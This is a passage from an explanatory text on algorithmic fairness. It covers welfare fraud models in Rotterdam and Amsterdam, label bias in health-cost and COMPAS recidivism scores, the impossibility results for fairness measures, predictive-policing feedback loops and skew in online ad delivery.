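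This experiment shows that the model responded to language, but not how often it was wrong about each group. The city withheld the fraud labels, so Braun and colleagues could not calculate false positive rates. The labels would not have settled the question either, because some groups may have had more recorded fraud only because the city had investigated them more. The case for keeping the model was weak anyway, since the city's own evaluation found it only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

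Rotterdam said its own tests had also found bias. It changed the set of features four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it came to regard the language features as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city's *reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, records that Rotterdam stopped developing an improved version because it could not rule out discrimination through data such as language skills.

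### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the national childcare benefits scandal came to light. It would screen new welfare applications for errors and send suspicious ones to investigators. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used only 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can follow.

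The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some features, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the project was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam took precautions against bias in its welfare fraud algorithm, but the first version was still biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

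| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure but the last. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications in this data needed investigation. With rates that far apart, no realistic model could equalise all four measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

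The model's labels came from the city's own staff, so past prejudice may have influenced it, but it had not simply copied the caseworkers' current errors. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people and men.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose there are 100 past cases with a Western nationality, of which 40 needed investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of which 60 did. Each Western case that needed investigation gets a weight of 1.25, so the 40 count as 50, and each non-Western one gets 0.83, so the 60 also count as 50. The cases that didn't need investigation get the opposite adjustment. Both groups now appear to need investigation equally often, so the model gains much less from features that reveal nationality.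 The developers must know everyone's nationality to do this, even though the model never receives it.

On the test data, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, although it widened the gap between parents and other applicants. From June to August 2023 the city tried the model on live applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city shelved it that November.

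Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. Over half the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established the cause. The pilot shows that balancing a model on old cases does not guarantee that it will be balanced on new ones.

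### The case for putting race back

Amsterdam used nationality to correct its model in training but left it out of the finished version. In medicine, some researchers argue that models should use race directly, because the same entry in a patient's file can mean different things for different groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson tested this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024). They studied 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black and the rest white, most of whom had enrolled at community health centres in the south-eastern United States. They built two models of the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer that differed only in whether they used race.

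A family history of the disease normally signals higher risk. Black participants had more cancer than white participants, but they reported a family history less often (5.9% against 8.4%) and were more likely not to know whether they had one. Their family records were probably less complete. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of cancer of those who did not, while among Black participants a reported history made no difference to the odds.

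The race-blind model used a single figure for family history, 1.26, for everyone. It underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for white ones. The model that included race allowed the figure to differ between the groups and was better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk under that model, compared with 66.1% under the race-blind one. If doctors used the scores to decide whom to screen, some Black patients would miss a test because race was left out.

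Incomplete family records explain only part of this difference. Among people with no reported family history, the model that included race estimated that Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than white participants. Even if one in ten of these Black participants had an unrecorded family history that raised their odds by 80%, the group's average odds would rise by only about 8%. Zink and colleagues name unequal screening, access to care and environment as other likely causes. Race in the model is therefore partly a proxy for conditions that a hospital could try to measure or improve.

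Adding race also did not make the model much better at ranking patients. The AUC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. The main benefit was to bring predicted risks closer to actual cancer rates in each group. Zink and colleagues caution that adding race may not help when the label itself is biased, since a model given race can then learn the label's errors for each group separately.

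## Predicting the wrong thing: health costs for illness, arrests for crime

A developer can train a model only on outcomes that someone has recorded, and these often stand in for what the developer wants to know. Insurers record what each patient's care cost, but not how ill the patient was. Police record arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) calls a systematic error in the recorded outcome "label bias". Random errors do less harm because they do not push the predictions for one group up or down.

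Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but treating a typical chronic illness for a year costs $10,000 in one group and $8,000 in the other, whose members see fewer specialists (the figures are invented). A hospital uses a model to predict each patient's costs and offers extra help to anyone with predicted costs of at least $20,000. Patients in the first group qualify with two such illnesses, while those in the second need three. The model may predict every bill correctly, so comparing its predictions with the bills would not reveal this disparity.

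### A score for future costs

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used example at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the program's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, along with the patients' medical records. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015.

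The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. For its programme, the hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
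| Average cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

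The two findings are compatible because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Among people with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

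Insured patients can still face obstacles to care. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, jobs and childcare, which are harder to manage on a low income, as well as distrust of the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Their data does not show how much each cause contributed to the gap in spending.

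Black patients were over-represented in the programme, but by less than their illness warranted. They made up 12% of the sample and 18% of those selected automatically. On average, they had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients but only 12% higher costs ($8,442 against $7,540). Comparing average scores would not have exposed the problem, because Black patients' scores were slightly higher, and the programme would easily have passed a test of selection rates like the four-fifths rule.

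Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients selected automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That second figure is well known, but it probably overstates what a better program would achieve. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which nobody knows in advance. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sicker white patients below the threshold.

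### Changing the label

Predicting cost was a defensible choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and costs are easy to obtain from insurance claims. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used prediction programs. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on ordinary care. Emergency and hospital costs, or illness itself, are therefore reasonable alternatives to total cost.

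To compare the options, they trained three models that differed only in the label. They used two-thirds of their data for training, excluding race, and the remaining third for testing. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
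| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, to 26.7%. The model became worse at finding the most expensive patients but better at finding the sickest, so a hospital that cares about both has to decide how to balance them. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the simulated 46.5%, because it comes from a model's actual predictions of patients' health.

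The hospital's doctors, who made many of the enrolment decisions, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's features and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used past data,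 and the company had not yet put the change into its product when the paper appeared.

Later researchers have looked for ways to detect a bad label before anyone builds a full model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, use a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records. They use its errors to estimate how much data it would need to learn each group's records. If the network would need clearly different amounts for Black and white patients labeled "high risk", the label may be selecting different kinds of patients in each group.

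With only 1,024 patients, half of them Black, the method found that the required amounts of data differed by a factor of about 1.4 when "high risk" meant high total costs. When it meant many chronic conditions, there was no statistically significant difference. This agrees with the retraining results, but Gulamali and colleagues already knew which label was biased. The method can compare only labels that someone has collected, and similar results for two groups of patients do not prove that a label measures their needs correctly.

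### The COMPAS dispute

Patients who get high scores from the hospital's program receive help, so Black patients missed out when their scores were too low for how ill they were. In a criminal court, a high score can count against a defendant, and the best-known complaint is that Black defendants' scores were too high.

COMPAS is a set of risk scores for criminal defendants, sold by the company Northpointe, which later became Equivant. Judges and officials in parts of the United States use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that the scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe told the reporters that the formula included education and employment, but it kept the exact calculation secret.

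The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept only the scores of people awaiting trial and searched court records for new arrests up to April 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

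| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, as a share of those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, as a share of those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, as a share of those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, and white defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score.

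In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a flag meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants because about six in ten flagged people in each group were rearrested. It also said the reporters had ignored the difference in base rates and had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium as well as high scores as flags. ProPublica replied that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones.

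Three criminal-justice researchers, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, also defended the score in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They calculated rearrest rates at each level of risk. The rates were 29% for white and 35% for Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% with medium scores, and 73% and 75% with high scores. On these figures the score was close to calibrated. The researchers also objected that ProPublica had tested the score on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed it for people on probation. ProPublica answered that Broward County mainly used it on people awaiting trial. If the researchers are right about the design, their objection applies to the county as much as to ProPublica.

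In its own analysis, Northpointe compared the score's accuracy by race using smoothed curves, even though COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. ProPublica plotted the curves without smoothing and found visible differences between the races. Its reporters also admitted a small error in their time data, which affected four of 10,985 people and did not change the results.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a larger mistake. To follow everyone for two years, ProPublica's reporters needed to exclude all defendants scored after 1 April 2014. They excluded those who had not been rearrested but kept 998 who had. Northpointe, and Flores and colleagues, had both reanalysed the same data without noticing this.

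Removing the 998 people lowers the base rates to 43% for Black and 30% for white defendants. The share of flagged people who were rearrested, Northpointe's preferred measure, falls to 55% and 49%, and the gap between the groups grows from four percentage points to six. The false positive rates stay the same, because they depend only on people who were not rearrested. The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact and weakens Northpointe's defence.

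### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe used different measures, and a formula connects them. Let p be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom the score misses) and PPV the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend). For the moment, rearrest will count as reoffending.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

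FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to explain the dispute. If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people reoffend and the score flags 30 of them. Those 30 are 60% of all flags, so the score also wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, 40 people reoffend. The score flags 24 of them and wrongly flags 16 of the other 60, a false positive rate of 0.27. The gap comes entirely from the base rates, because PPV and FNR are the same in both groups. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, by contrast, the score also missed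 different shares of defaulters in the two groups.

In ProPublica's Broward figures, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The formula also splits this ratio into three factors that multiply together. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63, and the lower false negative rate for Black defendants contributes 1.38. Their slightly higher positive predictive value narrows the gap by a factor of 0.85.

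A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but this would involve a trade-off. Chouldechova calculated that if the score kept positive predictive value (PPV) equal and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. The developer could instead let PPV differ, for instance by setting a different threshold for each race. She thought this might be preferable in some cases, although the same score would then lead to different treatment depending on the defendant's race.

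Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved more generally that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of reoffending. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for those who do not. A score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of judges who estimate risk would not avoid the conflict.

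These results make unequal false positive rates weaker evidence of a biased formula, since a calibrated score will normally produce unequal error rates when base rates differ. They do not show that COMPAS is harmless, because a score whose flags are equally reliable for both groups can still place a heavier burden on one of them. Chouldechova considered a hypothetical sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties were 12 months apart, the Broward false positive rates would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend served about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who also did not.

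Another dispute was whether COMPAS scored similar defendants differently by race. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history, the current charge and later rearrest. Chouldechova made similar adjustments, looking only at people who were not rearrested, and found that Black defendants still had 1.72 times the odds of being flagged. These adjustments leave out much of what the COMPAS questionnaire covers, including education and employment, so those answers could explain the remaining gap.

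It could also come from a poor fit for age. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct parts of the formula from public data. It concluded that age affects the score in a more complicated way than ProPublica had assumed, and that the score need not depend on race once this is taken into account. It also found that officials may often have miscalculated the scores. While the formula stays secret, outsiders can test such explanations only indirectly.

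### Arrest as a measure of crime

Everyone in the dispute measured reoffending by arrest, which Chouldechova openly acknowledged was a problem. According to the FBI, police cleared 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people both sides counted as not having reoffended probably had.

Comparisons between the groups would suffer less if police missed offenders in both equally often. But suppose the earlier base rates of 0.5 and 0.4 are arrest rates for two groups of 100 people, and that 60 people in each group actually committed a new crime. Police then caught 50 of the offenders in the first group and 40 in the second. If the score flags 60% of offenders whether or not police catch them, it flags 6 uncaught offenders in the first group and 12 in the second, all of whom would be counted as false positives in the arrest data.

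| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, as a share of those flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Actually reoffended, as a share of those flagged | 72% | 90% |
| False positive rate, measured by arrests | 40% | 27% |
| False positive rate, measured by crimes | 35% | 10% |

In this invented example, a flag is equally reliable in both groups when checked against arrests, as Northpointe said of COMPAS, but the score puts the first group at a large disadvantage when checked against crimes. The difference in base rates, which seemed to explain the unequal false positive rates, came entirely from policing. If police caught offenders in the second group more often instead, that group would be at a disadvantage.

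The evidence on real arrests is mixed. For drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for violations, there is ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

Arrests for violent crime are considered a better measure of offending, partly because victims' descriptions of offenders roughly match the racial make-up of those arrested. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this measure in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders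 at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

Most of that gap arose because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents with a history of mistreatment by police may be less willing to cooperate. Neither explanation implies favourable treatment, but the lower arrest rate could lead a model trained on arrests for robbery or assault to underestimate the risk from some Black offenders, whereas the usual concern is that such models overestimate it. The research covers only incidents that police knew about, and the estimated effect of race varied with the crimes examined.

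COMPAS's general score covers minor offences as well as violent ones, so this evidence does not settle which way its label is biased. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compared otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data and found a gap in their recidivism rates of 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method. It attributes the gap to racial bias. The gap is similar to earlier estimates of bias in arrests, which the paper treats as strong but not conclusive evidence that arrests are the source. Differences in people's circumstances that the data leaves out could also contribute to the gap.

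Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that adding a feature can make a model worse when its label is biased, though developers usually assume that another feature will either help or make no difference. If a feature is associated with more arrests but less crime among people who are otherwise alike in the data, adding it will generally improve predictions of arrest and worsen predictions of crime.

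For example, suppose half the people in every neighbourhood commit one offence a year and half commit two. Suppose also that police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a tenth in another. In the heavily policed neighbourhood, people arrested exactly once last year will commit 1.5 offences on average next year and be arrested 0.75 times. People with the same record in the other neighbourhood will be arrested only 0.16 times but commit 1.64 offences, because someone caught despite light policing is more likely to be a frequent offender. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will give the first group a far higher score, although its members commit slightly fewer crimes. A model that doesn't use neighbourhood will score the two groups equally, which is closer to their actual rates of offending.

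Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then examined the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later crimes, because no agency has a list of offences that includes the unreported and unsolved ones. Developers deciding whether to drop neighbourhood from a real model therefore have to rely on an assumption about crime that they usually cannot check.

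The Broward data has the same gap, because it records arrests rather than crimes. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare medical costs with blood tests and diagnoses to find out how biased their label was. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had a second measure of crime, so neither could tell how much of the difference in rearrest rates reflects what defendants did and how much reflects where police patrolled or whom they chose to arrest. Even with a perfect record of crimes, a court would still have to decide whether it is worse to detain someone who would not have reoffended or to release someone who will, and that choice affects which error rates it should care about most.

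## Systems that shape their own training data: police patrols and online adverts

Police record more crime where they patrol more, which is one reason arrests are a doubtful measure of crime. Some police forces give their records to software that predicts where crime will happen, then send extra patrols to those places. The officers record the crime they find there, and the software learns from the new records. This is a feedback loop, in which people act on a system's output and their actions determine what data it learns from next. If the first prediction was too high, the new records can make it look right, because officers spent less time looking elsewhere.

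A feedback loop can also leave gaps in the data. Once the bank in the loan table stops lending in the south, it collects no more records of southerners who repay, so it never finds out which refusals were mistakes.

### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol, an American company, sold patrol-prediction software to police forces and was one of the few vendors to publish its algorithm. The software uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and its founders called it race-neutral. It borrows from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in area r at time t:

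λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ_r is the area's background rate, and the sum adds an amount for each crime that police recorded there at an earlier time tᵢ. The number θ sets the size of that amount, and ω sets how quickly it fades. Unrecorded crimes do not enter the formula.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran this algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. They chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. They estimated how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs by combining a 2011 national survey with a computer-generated population that matched Oakland's demographics. The estimated rate was fairly uniform across the city and similar across races. The American Mathematical Society puts it at just over 15% for white residents and slightly lower for other groups.

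In the police records, by contrast, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them. Lum and Isaac used the algorithm to predict drug crime in every square of a city grid for every day of 2011, and counted how often it would have sent extra patrols to each square. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

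That disparity came from the original records alone, because the simulated patrols had not yet added anything to the data. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime in the squares the algorithm picked, and they added these incidents to its data. The gap between the algorithm's predictions for targeted squares and for other squares kept growing. Since the 20% is an assumption, the simulation indicates the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

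Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where drug users live may not match a map of drug crime. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. People may travel across town to a party, so the comparison remains approximate, but this could hardly explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

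PredPol's stronger objection was that it did not predict drug crime. It told reporters that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. PredPol thereby conceded the problem for drug crime and moved the argument to offences such as car theft, which victims usually report. Lum and Isaac responded that residents' willingness to call the police also varies between neighbourhoods.

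### Five days with two equal districts

Ensign and colleagues studied the loop with an urn model. Suppose one officer covers two districts with the same amount of crime. Each ball in the urn represents a recorded incident, red for the north and black for the south, and the urn starts with one of each. Every morning the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

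Assume that the officer always finds one; a lower chance would only slow the process down. The first five days might go like this.

| Day | Chance that the officer goes north | Where the officer goes | Northern and southern balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | North | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | North | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | South | 3 and 2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | North | 4 and 2 |
| 5 | 2/3 | North | 5 and 2 |

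On the sixth morning the officer has a 71% chance of going north, although crime is the same in both districts. Splits this uneven are common. After five days, every split from 6–1 to 1–6 is equally likely, so two times in three one district will have at least five of the seven recorded incidents. If the police tossed a coin each morning instead, that would happen only three times in eight, and over the years each district's share would approach half. In the urn, the northern share settles at a random level, and with one ball of each colour at the start, every level between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

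A longer record of past incidents makes the result less random but preserves any skew in it. If the urn starts with 600 northern and 400 southern incidents because police used to patrol the north more, the northern share will almost certainly settle within five percentage points of 60%.

When crime rates differ, the urn exaggerates the difference. Let n be the number of balls for a district and λ the chance that a patrol there finds a crime. The probability that the next recorded incident comes from district A is

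n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

District B's higher crime rate therefore multiplies the advantage it already has in patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that if patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. This can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 incidents, B would typically have only about twice as many as A after some 300,000 recorded incidents, which would take one officer thousands of years to record.

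The feedback loop works faster if the software stops using old records, as PredPol does, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with an urn model of two Oakland districts. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there.

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop, since people can report a crime no matter where the officer is. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, the model's formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct share. PredPol's own algorithm seemed less stable than the urn model, and Ensign and colleagues found signs of runaway feedback even when the data included many reports.

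Ensign and colleagues also proposed a remedy that leaves the software unchanged. If police go to one district 90% of the time, they should discard 90% of the incidents officers discover there and only 10% of those discovered in the other district, so that districts with equal crime produce equal records. In simulations this kept PredPol's predictions near the correct split, though they remained noisy. However, the method corrects only for how often officers visit. It would not help if officers stopped more people for the same behaviour in one district than in another, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when records do not follow true crime rates.

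### PredPol in use

Lum and Isaac simulated PredPol's predictions because police forces had not published the real ones. The Markup (2021), a newsroom that investigates technology, later obtained predictions the company had made for its customers and found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This confirms the pattern of targeting outside a simulation but does not establish that a feedback loop caused it. Establishing the cause would require a count of the crimes police never recorded, or a comparison of predictions before and after the patrols.

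PredPol's founders published their own study in 2018, using data from Los Angeles. The Markup reports that they found people of colour were arrested at about the same overall rate whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts. But human analysts often work from the same police records, so both sets of choices could be skewed in the same way.

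### Adverts that mention an arrest

Advertising systems learn from clicks, and people can click only on the adverts they are shown. When an advertiser gives Google several versions of an advert's text, Google first shows them equally often and then favours whichever gets more clicks. If people click more on one version when they search for a Black person's name, the system will show that version more often for such names, even though no one has given it any data about race.

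Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, investigated adverts for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, after a search for her own name brought up one that wrongly suggested she had an arrest record. She collected 2,184 full names of real people with first names given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn, or mostly to white babies, such as Jill. Photographs she found online matched the expected race for 88% of the Black-associated names and 96% of the white-associated ones. In autumn 2012 she searched for each name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried adverts supplied by Google.

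| Instant Checkmate adverts | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Number on Reuters.com | 488 | 638 |
| Share that mentioned arrest | 60% | 48% |
| Number on Google.com | 366 | 66 |
| Share that suggested an arrest record | 92% | 80% |

On Reuters.com, an advert for a Black-associated name was 25% more likely to mention arrest, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 0.1%. Sweeney also calculated a four-fifths ratio, treating a neutral advert as the favourable outcome, and got 0.77 on Reuters.com and 0.40 on Google.com. Both are below the 0.8 threshold, although that rule concerns employment rather than advertising. The pattern had exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew "arrest" adverts 81% of the time on Reuters.com.

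On Google.com, the number of adverts differed even more than their wording did. An Instant Checkmate advert appeared for about 44% of the Black-associated names and 5% of the white-associated ones. The people with white-associated names in Sweeney's sample tended to have a larger online presence, which might explain part of this gap.

Arrest records did not explain the wording. Three women called Jill, for example, had records in Instant Checkmate's database, but the adverts for their names were neutral. The company could have supplied different texts for different names, but its representatives told Sweeney that it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, clicks are a more likely cause, but Sweeney had no data on them and left the question open.

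### Separating Facebook's choices from the advertiser's

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience but rarely has the budget to reach everyone in it. Each time Facebook has space to show someone an advert, it holds an auction. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on Facebook's prediction of how that person will respond. Both the advertiser's targeting and Facebook's selection of who sees the advert can therefore skew the audience.

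Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought hundreds of adverts to isolate the platform's choice of who in a target audience sees an advert. Within each experiment they kept the target audience, bidding strategy and timing the same. They tested the effect of budget separately, by running one advert with daily limits from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. In all the other experiments they kept budgets equal, so each advert faced the same competition and only its content could explain a difference in its audience.

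They then tested whether the skew came from users' reactions. They took pictures likely to appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all adult users in the United States, men made up roughly 60% of the audience for the invisible "male" pictures and 45% for the "female" ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images itself. In another test, they swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert after six and a half hours. The proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

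The skew in these results was there from the start of a campaign, so it did not depend on clicks on that particular advert. Facebook bases its predictions on how people responded to earlier adverts, so a new job advert can inherit a skew from them.

Facebook reports an audience's sex but not its race, so Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. They built an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Facebook reported which regions an advert reached, so the region indicated the voter's race.

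The job adverts covered eleven kinds of work, with five pictures for each. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitors reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. At the extremes, the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver adverts was 75% Black. Among the housing adverts, the estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy.

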